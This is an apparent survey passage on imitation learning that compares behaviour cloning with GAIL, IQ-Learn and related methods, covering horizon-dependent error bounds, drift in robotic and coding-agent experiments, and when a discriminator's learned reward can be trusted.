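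The 2022 analysis explains this for tasks that resemble Cliff, in which a wrong action leads to a bad state with no way back, as when a walking robot falls over. On these tasks, the adversarial method's loss is of order min(1, √(|*S*|/*N*)), so it stays within about one step's reward however long the task is. Suppose that at step 40 the car is in a state that no demonstration contains, but the demonstrations show the expert on the road at steps 41 to 100. The policy can match those later states only if its action keeps the car on the road, so it learns that action even though no demonstration shows what to do in that state. BC fits each step separately, so it can't use the later states to learn what to do at step 40.

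The guidance disappears if the states are unconnected. If a car must stay in its starting lane for the whole drive, its current action doesn't affect which states it can match later. Xu and colleagues prove that on tasks of this kind the adversarial method's loss grows in proportion to the horizon.

### What makes a task recoverable

Swamy and colleagues treat BC, GAIL and related methods as ways of matching the expert's moments. A **moment** is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, such as the car's average distance from the centre. If the learner matches the expert's moments for a set of functions that includes the true reward, it earns the same return as the expert. The methods differ in which functions they use and whether they match them on the expert's states or the learner's.

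| What the method matches | Examples | What it needs besides demonstrations | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on the learner's runs | GAIL, SQIL | The environment | ε*T* |
| Action values, on the expert's states | BC | Nothing | ε*T*² |
| Action values, on the learner's states | DAgger | The environment and an expert who answers questions | ε*uT* |

In DAgger, the expert labels the states that the learner reaches with the actions it would take there. DAgger's bound contains the **recoverability** constant *u*, which is roughly the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Papers also write it as *H* or μ. For a car pointing half a degree off course, *u* is small because a good driver straightens it within a second. At the cliff, *u* is about *T* because even the expert can't climb back up, and DAgger's bound becomes as bad as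 BC's. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) likewise cites an earlier proof that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, growth with the square of the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case even if the learner can query the expert.

This limit applies to GAIL too. If a road runs along the edge of a cliff for all 100 steps, a policy that goes over with probability 0.001 at each step loses about 5 points on average, whichever method produced it. To reduce the loss to 0.1, the policy can make that mistake only about once in 50,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that, on tasks without recovery, keeping the loss linear in the horizon requires an action error that shrinks as the horizon grows. GAIL's bound still holds, but a given occupancy mismatch becomes harder to reach.

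Achieving the better bound also requires a harder search. Suppose there are three steering choices at each step and every choice leads to a different state. Over 100 steps there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible drives, and a method that matches rewards may have to search among them. BC only has to make 100 separate choices among three options. GAIL's reinforcement-learning step may never find the good drives, in which case the bound guarantees little.

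### A loop with one missing state

Garg and colleagues tested the value of practice on a small 100-step task, the Loop MDP (Markov decision process). From the starting state *s*₀, the right action leads to *s*₁ half the time and to *s*₂ the other half. The agent can collect reward in *s*₁, and one action in *s*₂ leads to *s*₁. Every method received the same single demonstration, in which the expert went from *s*₀ straight to *s*₁.

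BC scored 54 ± 5, while SQIL and the online version of IQ-Learn both scored 100. In about half of its episodes, BC's policy reached *s*₁ and did well. In the others it reached *s*₂, where it had no training data, chose the wrong action and earned nothing.

A SQIL learner can learn through practice what the demonstration leaves out. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's own. Suppose these rewards average 0.5 per step in *s*₁. At γ = 0.99, and ignoring the end of the episode, being in *s*₁ then has a value of about 50. Going back from *s*₂ earns no immediate reward but leads to *s*₁, so its value is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, while staying in *s*₂ forever has a value of 0. The demonstration makes *s*₁ valuable, and the learner finds out how to get there through its own attempts in *s*₂. IQ-Learn also passes value back from later states, through the soft Bellman equation.

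The task is easier than many real ones because the expert visits *s*₂ in half of all episodes, and the single demonstration happened to miss it. With ten random demonstrations, the chance that all of them would miss it is about one in a thousand, so BC would probably have learned the correction too. A careful human driver, however, might never be 80 centimetres off centre, in which case more recordings of the same driving would not help. Garg and colleagues mention lane-keeping as a case in which methods that account for the dynamics should have this advantage.

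Training in the environment doesn't show the policy how the expert would have corrected the drift. At 80 centimetres, the discriminator has no expert data and can learn to score every steering angle as "learner". The policy then has an incentive to get back quickly, but not to steer as smoothly as a human driver would. If passengers care about smoothness, someone has to demonstrate smooth corrections or add smoothness to the reward.

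### Three regimes of covariate shift

According to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), whether BC's policy will drift badly depends on two properties of the task. The first is whether the learner's network can represent the expert's policy, and the second is whether the expert visits all the states that the learner will reach.

In the *easy* regime, the network is flexible enough to represent the expert, so enough demonstrations bring ε, and therefore *T*²ε, down to zero. Spencer and colleagues place most of the usual benchmarks in this regime because they found that plain BC came close to the expert on them.

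In the *Goldilocks* regime, the network can't represent the expert, so some error remains however much data there is. But the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. Let *C* be the largest ratio between the learner's and the expert's frequency of visiting any state. BC's loss is then at most

$$\min(TCu\,\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon)$$

With *T* = 100, ε = 0.001 and *u* = 1, the bound is 0.5 when *C* is 5 and 2 when *C* is 20, and it stays at 10 once *C* reaches 100. A simulator can help by showing how often the learner visits each state, so that training can give more weight to the expert's data from the states that matter.

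In the *hard* regime, the network can't represent the expert and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, so *C* is infinite and only the *T*²ε bound remains. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the learner must be able to query the expert. This seems too strong for recoverable tasks, because a GAIL policy can learn to return from 80 centimetres without any expert data from there. Swamy and colleagues also find that training in the environment prevents errors from compounding when the learner can recover quickly.

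An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a driving network receives the previous action as an input. A human who was braking a tenth of a second ago is nearly always still braking, so a network that repeats the last action has a very low error on recorded drives. Its few errors occur when the driver changes pedals. Once it brakes by mistake on the road, braking becomes its next input and it keeps braking. Other researchers had attributed this behaviour to confusion between cause and correlation. Spencer and colleagues attribute it to covariate shift combined with limited data or an inadequate network, since the learner can observe all the relevant variables.

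### Does BC have to suffer from long horizons?

The strongest challenge to the classical picture comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They study BC trained, as usual, on the log-probability of the expert's actions (the log loss). For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

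Here *J* is the expected total reward, *R* is now the range of the total reward over a whole run, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The horizon *T* doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of *R*, whether a run takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, *R* equals *T* and the bound grows linearly with *T*, as GAIL's does.

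This does not contradict the *T*²ε bound, which Foster and colleagues accept as tight. The classical bound keeps the error per step fixed as the horizon grows, whereas theirs keeps the number of demonstrations fixed. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean one wrong action in a tenth of all drives, or 100 wrong actions in a thousandth of them. The classical argument has to allow for the first case. Foster and colleagues instead limit the chance of any disagreement during a whole drive. That chance is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving, because the two visit the same states until they first disagree. *n* complete demonstrations limit it directly, however long each one is. At Cliff, 1,000 demonstrations contain 1,000 examples of the first action, so a learner that fits them well can't still have a 10% chance of going over the edge.

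The two sides therefore differ in what they assume about the learner and the expert:

- **The candidate policies include the expert's.** If even the best candidate has an average action error of ε on the expert's states, the loss can again be as large as *RT*ε, and more data won't remove it. Under a stricter measure of how far the candidates are from the expert, the factor of *T* disappears.
- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step.** Most neural-network policies do. If the learner has to find a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with *T*, and the loss can grow with *T*² when every step earns reward.
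- **The expert is deterministic.** With a random expert the loss shrinks only as 1/√*n*, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with *T*². It grows linearly if no single action changes the expected return by much.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that queries the expert can improve on their rate for every task. They mostly leave GAIL aside, but note that access to the environment, without further help from the expert, can sometimes reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

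Their experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert. The loss, as a share of the expert's reward, stayed roughly constant on the robot and fell slightly on BeamRider. On a task of completing sequences of brackets, the loss rose with sequence length. They attribute the increase to the expert's network, which has to be more complex for longer sequences.

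*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) later found limits to the result in tasks where the learner can observe only part of the state. BC's loss depended strongly on the horizon, even after adjustment for its error in predicting actions, and DAgger's depended on it less. The paper suggests that a mismatch between the learner's policies and the expert's may matter more than a shortage of data. That fits the first condition in the list, although one set of experiments can't settle the question.

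Continuous actions are a more serious problem. A learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so for a policy that outputs a single angle, the chance of at least one disagreement is close to 1 and the bound is useless. How far the policy drifts depends on how small differences grow. If every step enlarges a deviation by 5%, an error of one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

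*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the learned policy is smooth and has a simple form of randomness, the growth can be exponential even when the expert and the physical system both damp out small disturbances. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes these results as a reason to change how the robot acts and how the expert collects data, since a better learning procedure alone isn't enough.

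Most of the conditions for the favourable result fail when a learner with a camera imitates a human driver. The human is not deterministic, notices things that the camera misses, and chooses steering angles from a continuous range. BC may still work well here, but Foster and colleagues' theorem is not a reason to expect it. The theorem is more relevant to simulated benchmarks with discrete actions, where the expert is a neural network and the learner can copy its architecture.

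### What GAIL's linear bound assumes

GAIL's guarantee has conditions of its own. For a finite number of samples, Xu and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that, with high probability,

$$V_{\pi_E}-V_{\pi}\le\frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{approximation}+\text{estimation}+\text{optimisation}\big)$$

The approximation error is the mismatch that remains even with the best policy the network can represent. The other terms correspond to things an engineer can at least partly check.

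A small bound requires enough demonstrations, because the estimation error comes from using a sample in place of the expert's full occupancy measure. Part of this error is 12√(log(2/δ)/*m*) for *m* independent state-action pairs and discriminator outputs between −1 and 1. With 10,000 pairs, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and the factor ‖*r*‖ equal to 1, this part alone allows a loss of about 23. Reducing that to 1 would take about 5.3 million pairs. At ten steps a second, that is nearly 150 hours of driving, and consecutive steps are far from independent. GAIL often needs much less data in practice, so the bound is a better guide to how the loss scales than to its size.

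The proof requires the set of discriminators to be rich enough that some weighted sum of them, plus a constant, equals the true reward. The factor ‖*r*‖ measures how much weight this takes. If the discriminator receives the steering angle but not the car's position, it may be unable to distinguish a centred car from one on the verge. The measured mismatch can then be zero even though the policy drives badly. A richer set of discriminators reduces this risk but increases the estimation error. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues controlled this richness by penalising steep discriminators, and a moderate penalty worked better than a very strong one or none.

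The optimisation error is the gap between the trained policy and the best available match. Xu and colleagues include it in the bound but do not analyse how well reinforcement learning reduces it. If the discriminator still separates the two sets of drives easily at the end of training, that is a sign that either this error or the approximation error is large. Failure to separate them is weaker evidence that both errors are small, because the discriminator may be a poor classifier.

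The bound assumes that the test environment is like the one in which GAIL trained the policy. The returns on both sides come from the training environment, and no term covers a change in the dynamics or in where the car starts. If the simulated car responds to the steering wheel more slowly than the real one, the policy may have learned corrections that overshoot on a real road. It would then reach states that neither the expert nor the policy visited in training, and matching the expert in the simulator would no longer limit its loss.

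## How much learned policies drift in experiments

The error bounds describe worst cases, so to find out how far a particular policy drifts, researchers have to run it and compare the result with the expert. Most papers compare returns, since a policy that leaves the expert's states usually earns less. But a low return can have other causes, such as a network that never learned the task. Some researchers therefore map the states the policy visits, measure the distance between its history and the expert's, or start it somewhere the expert never started.

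Error on held-out demonstrations can help detect drift when paired with a measure of task performance, but not by itself. If a policy gets better at predicting the expert's actions but no better at the task, drift is one likely reason.

### Sixty times more data, the same gap

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) makes this comparison on Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnets under the board to move pegs and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. The state is 12 numbers: the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs. The policy chooses a velocity for its peg 50 times a second. An episode ends when the ball enters a goal, when a peg falls into a goal, or after five seconds. The expert is a reinforcement-learning policy that wins only 10% of its games against a recreational human player, so imitating it perfectly would not produce a strong player.

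They trained BC in simulation on 80,000, 250,000, one million and five million steps of the expert's play, with five networks for each amount. The held-out R², the share of the variation in the expert's actions that the policy predicts, rose from 0.44 to 0.57, 0.62 and 0.67. But the policies' goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) did not improve, staying about 0.015 per episode below the expert's for every amount of data.

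Sohm and colleagues call this pattern "consistent with compounding error", which seems right, but other explanations are possible. The opponent also pushes the policy into unfamiliar states, and they did not separate the drift it causes from the drift caused by the policy's own errors. They tested only one small network design, with two layers of 64 units.

The policy may also have lacked information about the ball's speed. In the benchmark's human recordings, the velocities nearly determine the action, because the actions are derived from changes in the peg's position. Sohm and colleagues therefore set the velocities to zero when training BC. If they also did this for the expert's play, as their description suggests, more demonstrations would not have supplied the missing speed.

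The measurement is also noisy enough that an improvement closing half the gap could easily have gone unnoticed. Each side scores roughly once in ten episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the number used in the benchmark's other comparisons, the average goal difference per episode would have a standard error of about 0.014 from chance alone. Averaging over five networks reduces this to 0.006.

A map of peg positions shows drift more directly. A BC policy trained on 80,000 steps of human play spends much of its time against the walls, where the human players' pegs rarely go. Sohm and colleagues explain that a collision pushes the peg into a region without demonstrations, and the policy hasn't learned to return from there. The car 80 centimetres from the lane centre has the same problem.

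Something similar happened on the physical robot. The expert and the BC policy trained on five million steps both played one human opponent, for 7.3 minutes in total. BC engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert. It was also slower to regain contact after losing the ball, with a 90th percentile time of 5.6 seconds, compared with 3.4 for the expert.

Yet BC's behaviour changed less between simulation and robot than the expert's did (a normalised distance of 0.05 against 0.15). This distance compares each policy with itself, so it measures how faithfully the policy transfers to the hardware, not how well it plays.

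### GAIL on the same board

GAIL trains in the environment, so it should have a better chance of learning to move away from the walls. In self-play in the same simulator, GAIL scored 0.116 goals per episode and BC scored 0.102. GAIL also lost its peg in a goal more often, 0.201 times per episode compared with 0.157 for BC. When the two played each other, GAIL scored about 1.36 goals for each one it conceded. Sohm and colleagues describe its play as passive, with the peg drifting towards the centre. They trained only one policy with each method, so the small differences in goals may not recur in another training run.

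They then tested what the discriminator had learned by taking states from the expert's play, changing only the distance between peg and ball, and recording the logit. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0), so the discriminator had learned that the expert stays near the ball. But the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to probabilities between 0.50 and 0.52. With an ideal discriminator, a logit of 0.09 would mean that the expert visits a state-action pair only 9% more often than the learner.

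Sohm and colleagues warn against concluding that the reward was too flat to teach the policy anything, because the expert's and the policy's actions were on different scales. The expert's commands stay within 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator may have told them apart by speed alone. Sohm and colleagues treat the probe as a measure of how the discriminator responds to one variable, and do not attribute the poor play to a fundamental limitation of GAIL.

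The mismatch also makes the discriminator's reported accuracy of 55–60% surprising. A rule that labelled any speed above 0.5 metres per second as the learner's would have classified nearly every step correctly. Perhaps the training code rescaled the actions before passing them to the discriminator. Another possible cause is that the researchers froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's samples exceeded 75%, to keep training stable. In either case, an accuracy near 50% does not show that GAIL had matched the expert's occupancy measure. Anyone repeating the experiment should first give the learner the expert's speed limit.

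Another experiment on the benchmark shows that a single training run can be misleading. Sohm and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, starting either from a BC policy or from random weights. When the reward counted only goals, the share of episodes that ended with a peg in a goal averaged 13% for policies that started from BC and 34% for those that started from random weights. But two of the five runs from random weights raised that average heavily, with rates of 49% and 56%, while the other three stayed between 18% and 29%. The difference between the averages was not statistically clear.

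With a more detailed reward, starting from BC had no detectable effect. It had appeared to do harm in an earlier comparison, which used a single run and a different opponent.

### The same baselines in different hands

The usual benchmarks for GAIL and BC are simulated robots. Garg and colleagues gave every method in their comparison ten demonstrations. The table shows the returns and spread they reported.

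| Task | Random policy | BC | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 14 | 1345 ± 422 | 3322 ± 510 | 3529 ± 15 | 3533 |
| Half-Cheetah | −282 | 2701 ± 950 | 4280 ± 1002 | 5154 ± 82 | 5098 |
| Walker | 1 | 3730 ± 1440 | 4417 ± 420 | 5212 ± 85 | 5274 |
| Ant | −70 | 2272 ± 472 | 3997 ± 312 | 4683 ± 67 | 4700 |
| Humanoid | 123 | 2057 ± 843 | 372 ± 51 | 5288 ± 73 | 5313 |

GAIL beats BC on four of the five tasks. On Hopper, GAIL reaches 94% of the expert's return and BC only 38%, as expected if practice prevents drift. On Humanoid, the most complex robot of the five, GAIL reaches 7% and BC 39%. GAIL scores not far above a random policy there, so it probably never learned to walk. In terms of the error bound, this is more likely an optimisation error than drift from learned behaviour.

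Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *RILe*. Their method, RILe, adds a third network to GAIL's two to learn what reward to give the policy. On Humanoid with clean demonstrations, GAIL scored 5709 and IQ-Learn 327. When they added random noise of 0.2 to the states in the demonstrations, GAIL scored 5147 and IQ-Learn 243. With noise of 0.5, GAIL fell to 917, while AIRL still scored 4780.

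IQ-Learn had already failed on clean data, so the noise can't explain its low scores. It also failed on the simpler robots, scoring 310 on Hopper, 270 on Walker and 755 on Half-Cheetah. Garg and colleagues had matched or nearly matched the expert on all three with IQ-Learn.

The set-ups differ. Albaba and colleagues used 25 demonstrations per task from Garg and colleagues' published collection, so IQ-Learn had more data than in the earlier experiments. They trained each method once and evaluated the result with ten random seeds. They tuned GAIL settings such as the learning rate and discriminator size, whereas Garg and colleagues used a standard public implementation. GAIL's score of 5709 exceeds the 5313 that Garg and colleagues list for the expert, so the simulator version or scoring method may also differ.

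IQ-Learn's entropy coefficient controls how strongly training rewards randomness in the policy. Garg and colleagues found that 0.01 worked well on these robots. Albaba and colleagues searched between 0.05 and 1 and chose 0.2, which is twenty times as high. They also chose a policy learning rate ten times higher than the one recommended for complex tasks. But these choices may not be the whole explanation, because Albaba and colleagues write that they could not reproduce IQ-Learn's results even with the original code and settings. For another comparison in the same paper, they used IQ-Learn's published scores instead of their own.

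Both teams were promoting a new method, and each reports that a competing method fails on a robot where the other team made it work. The failures are therefore weak evidence about the methods. A score of 5709 shows that GAIL can learn Humanoid under some conditions, and 5288 shows the same for IQ-Learn, but 372 and 327 show only that one team didn't get a good result. (The failed attempt to reproduce IQ-Learn is still a warning for anyone who plans to use it.)

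Readers can check whether a paper's baseline comes close to its best published score on the same task, and whether the hyperparameter search included the settings recommended by the baseline's inventors. If neither is true, the comparison is weak evidence about which method drifts less. Comparing two versions of one method avoids much of this problem because the same people wrote and tuned the code for both.

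### Starting where the expert never started

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) makes such a comparison by starting the craft in Lunar Lander at a position that no demonstration contains. It also tests a version of SQIL that learns from the demonstrations alone, without data from the environment. The table gives the best share of successful landings over 100 consecutive episodes.

| Method | Usual start | Shifted start |
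|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| GAIL | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| SQIL | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SQIL, demonstrations only | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Expert | 0.89 | 0.93 |

BC lands as well as the expert from the usual start but does no better than a random policy (0.10) from the new one. Without its data from the environment, SQIL does almost as badly as BC. Competitors again ran GAIL as a baseline, so its score of 0.67 may understate what it can do.

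In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues started the car at a right angle to the track. BC, which scored 698 from the usual start, drove straight ahead into the grass and scored −45. SQIL's score fell from 704 to 375, while the expert scored 480 from the new start. GAIL scored −66 even from the usual start, about the same as a random policy, so its score of −97 from the new start provides no information about drift.

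Garg and colleagues repeated the Lunar Lander test with IQ-Learn, starting the craft near the top left corner of the screen. With ten demonstrations and access to the environment, IQ-Learn learned to fly sideways to the usual starting area and then land as the expert does. It scored 250 on average, above the 200 usually required to solve the game. When IQ-Learn was trained without access to the environment, the craft tended to fly off the screen. They also found that it helped to penalise large rewards in the learner's states as well as the expert's, because the learned reward then generalised better beyond the demonstrations.

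On a task where a robot arm has to reach a target that moves between episodes, IQ-Learn with 20 demonstrations scored 735 with practice and 325 without. The expert averaged about 990. With 50 demonstrations, IQ-Learn with practice scored 926, GAIL 440 and BC 325, although here too Garg and colleagues ran the baselines.

In both Lunar Lander tests, the learners with access to the environment trained from the shifted start. The results are good evidence that such training can replace missing demonstrations, but they don't show that a finished policy will work from a start it never trained on. For example, Garg and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect a driving policy trained only from the middle of the lane to recover from the hard shoulder.

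Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, added random noise to the state while the trained policy was acting. They compared BC with three methods that build on it, but not with GAIL. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert, BC's score on Hopper fell from 95 without noise to 62, 36 and 10 as the noise rose to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. On Walker, it fell from 109 to 1.

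Some of this loss may not come from drift. If the noise affects what the policy observes, it would hurt the expert too, and Yoon and Seo give no score for an expert under the same noise. Their method, which also trains on lower-quality demonstrations covering more states, still scored 62 on Hopper at the highest noise level. So data from more states could have prevented part of BC's loss.

### Drift in coding agents

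Language models that fix software bugs also learn by imitation. A smaller model, the student, trains on recordings of a stronger one reading files, running tests and editing code. A recording can run to 80 turns, and the student's input at every turn includes everything it has done so far. An early mistake, such as looking for the bug in the wrong file, therefore stays in the input even if the student later changes course.

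Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far apart student and expert move. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that others had trained on its recordings by BC. Each model attempted ten problems 50 times. Another language model converted the history up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, which places similar histories close together. Lauffer and colleagues then calculated the Fréchet distance *d* between the two sets of embeddings at each turn:

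$$d^2=\lVert\mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ is the average and Σ the covariance of the embeddings, for the student (*S*) and the expert (*E*). The distance grows if the averages move apart or if one set becomes more spread out than the other. With a single variable, *d*² is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the student's car is on average 40 centimetres from the lane centre with a standard deviation of 20, and the expert's is on average 10 centimetres away with a standard deviation of 10, then *d*² is 30² + 10² and *d* is about 32 centimetres.

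For both students, the distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between two random samples of the expert's own attempts stayed very low, so the increase isn't just ordinary variation between attempts.

The increase does not measure how much harm the drift does. Two agents can fix the same bug by different routes, and because the history accumulates, early differences carry over into every later turn. The set of attempts being compared also changes, since only the longer ones reach the late turns. Each distance also comes from groups of only ten attempts, far too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 numbers well. Comparing samples of the expert's attempts with each other helps only with the problem of small groups.

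Training the students on data designed to counteract the drift gives better evidence that it matters. In an **on-policy expert correction**, the student starts a problem, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the expert takes over and finishes it. Lauffer and colleagues kept only the attempts that passed all the tests, removed those that got stuck in repetitive loops, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. The student learns what the expert would do after the student's own mistakes. DAgger also collects expert actions in the student's states, but one step at a time, so nobody can check whether the expert's recovery would have worked. The corrections don't have DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the student no longer generates the states after the switch.

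On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the corrections improved results over BC by a relative 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger one. The larger student solved 31.2% of the problems before this training, 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert recordings, and 40.0% after training instead on 2,000 recordings plus 961 corrections. The amounts of data are almost equal, so the kind of data probably made the difference. But the gap of four percentage points is only 20 problems, and its standard error would be about three points if the two models' successes were independent.

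The larger student's gain depended on which turns and attempts it was trained on. When Lauffer and colleagues trained it on its own turns as well as the expert's, it solved 31.8% of tasks, hardly more than before training. Including the student's own turns made no difference for the smaller student. Leaving repetitive attempts in the data reduced the larger student's result from 40.0% to 36.4%, even though those attempts had also passed the tests.

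If the corrections work by counteracting drift, later switches should help more, because the student has had longer to diverge. With equal amounts of data, students trained on switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the problems, respectively. The increase is in the expected direction, but it amounts to only eight problems out of 500, too few to show that later switching is better.

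## Where a discriminator's reward can be trusted

GAIL can teach a policy to recover from drift because the discriminator scores the states that the policy itself reaches. But these scores only compare the expert with the current policy, so a state's score can change as the policy changes.

### One manoeuvre, three rewards

The discriminator's reward for a manoeuvre depends on how often the current policy performs it, even when the manoeuvre is equally good driving each time. Suppose the human driver's occupancy for "30 centimetres right, steering gently left" is 0.02. If the policy's occupancy is 0.01, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.02/0.03, or 2/3, and the logit, which serves as the reward, is about 0.69. The policy does this too rarely, and the positive reward makes it more frequent. The logit falls to 0 when the policy's occupancy reaches 0.02, and to −0.69 if the policy overshoots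 to 0.04.

With perfect imitation, the expert and the policy have equal occupancies wherever the expert goes, and the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair there. This is why Fu and colleagues reject the discriminator as a reward. Its logit is 0 at all of these pairs, and Ho and Ermon's reward, −log(1 − *D*), is 0.69. A car in the centre of the lane gets the same score as a car 30 centimetres to the right, so the final discriminator need not contain any information about the task. (AIRL's logit is also 0 at this point, but its *f* equals log π, which still shows which actions the expert prefers.) Real discriminators don't quite reach this limit, but their remaining variation comes from noise and leftover differences between expert and policy, neither of which has to concern good driving.

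A discriminator's reward can stay constant even when the policies it compares fail completely at their task. In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained two policies side by side on a simulated humanoid robot. The first followed a recorded running motion, the second learned to match the first, and one discriminator compared the states they visited. Across runs, the researchers replaced more and more of the first policy's reward for following the recording with a reward for resembling the second policy. The discriminator's reward stayed at about 0.69 in every run. With no reward left for following the recording, both policies failed the task but still resembled each other.

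The same formula applies when one language model, the student, imitates the answers of another, the teacher. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher chooses answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The ideal reward is then log 16, or about 2.77, higher for A than for B. If the student later matches the teacher exactly, this gap shrinks to zero, even though A is as good an answer as before.

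### Reward extrapolation error

The discriminator's score is an extrapolation in states that neither the expert nor the policy visits, such as those on the hard shoulder. In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the resulting failure **reward extrapolation error**, which occurs when a learned reward misguides the policy in states unlike those it was fitted on. They attribute the error to demonstrations that cover few of the possible states and to networks flexible enough to take almost any value elsewhere, and reward ambiguity makes it worse.

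These errors do harm even if they average to zero, because training moves the policy towards situations with high learned reward. Suppose that a thousand situations off the road all have a true reward of −1, while the centre of the lane has a reward of 0. If the learned reward has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of the thousand situations will have a learned reward of about +0.6. If the policy can reach that situation and stay there, training will favour doing so over staying in the lane.

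Online training corrects such an error in three steps:

1. The policy discovers the overestimated spot and starts to visit it.
2. Its visits enter the discriminator's training data with the label "learner". The expert has no visits there, so the update lowers *D*.
3. The reward at the spot falls, and the next policy updates move the car away.

Training corrects an error in the discriminator's reward only after the policy has visited the states where the reward is wrong. This does little harm in a simulator, but on a real road the car has to leave its lane before the error can be corrected.

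The correction may also fade as the student changes. Ma and colleagues describe a student that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The discriminator then sees few invented answers, so its training does little to keep their scores low, although the student could produce them again. To prevent this, they kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. With the same number of discriminator updates, average scores from language-model judges rose by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. In one training run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers dropped below chance once instead of six times. The score gains were small and came from three runs per student model, but they were positive on every dataset and with every judge.

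A frozen discriminator can't correct rewards it has overestimated. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that a student trained on a frozen discriminator was producing excessively long answers after about 300 updates, whereas training with a continually updated discriminator stayed stable for thousands of updates. In offline learning, the learner has only a fixed set of recordings, so its policy never visits the states with overestimated rewards and no new data can reveal the error. Yue and colleagues compensate by lowering the reward on steps that a learned dynamics model generates.

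A GAIL reward is therefore most trustworthy at states that the expert or the current policy visits, and only while the discriminator is still being trained. Even there, the reward can be unreliable in practice for several reasons.

### Discriminators that separate too easily

Early in training, a discriminator may be able to tell the policy's steps from the expert's almost perfectly. Suppose it outputs 0.001 for one of the policy's steps and 0.002 for a better one. Ho and Ermon's rewards for the two are then about 0.001 and 0.002, and noise in training can easily hide the difference, a problem called **saturation**. The logits, −6.9 and −6.2, preserve more of the difference, but they depend on the classifier being accurate at very low probabilities, and training does little to make it accurate there.

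Saturation is especially likely if the demonstrations differ from the policy's behaviour in some trivial way. Zhang and colleagues describe one cause in robots that learn from recordings of people. Converting human movements into a robot's joint angles introduces errors, such as feet that slide or sink into the ground. The robot can't reproduce these errors, so the discriminator can use them, rather than anything important about the movement, to identify the demonstrations.

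Camera images contain many more such clues. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that GAIL discriminators rely on details unrelated to the task, and that this lowers performance. If the human drove only in the evening and the policy practises at noon, the discriminator can tell them apart by the length of the shadows. The policy can't change the shadows, so good and bad steering both get low scores. The paper's remedy is to train the discriminator so that it cannot distinguish between chosen sets of images that differ only in irrelevant details.

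The result may be worse if the policy can influence the irrelevant detail. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy may then settle in a part of the state space where its behaviour makes no sense. The Klask discriminator with the narrow range of logits may also have relied on an unimportant difference, the peg's speed. Even so, Sohm and colleagues point out that the discriminator's response to the distance from the ball could help someone design a reward by hand.

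Making the demonstrations more varied can reduce saturation. When Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations from a fully trained, deterministic tracking policy, the discriminator soon separated them from the learner's behavior. Adding noise to the policy's actions with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the learner's, brought the logits close to zero. But the learner followed the recording most accurately when the noise was 0.03, and at 0.1 the tracking policy never succeeded.

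A smaller gap between the two sets of logits also did not always accompany more accurate tracking. In a comparison on 12 recorded motions, Zhang and colleagues' method produced a smaller gap than a standard adversarial method on all 12, but its tracking error was lower on only seven.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

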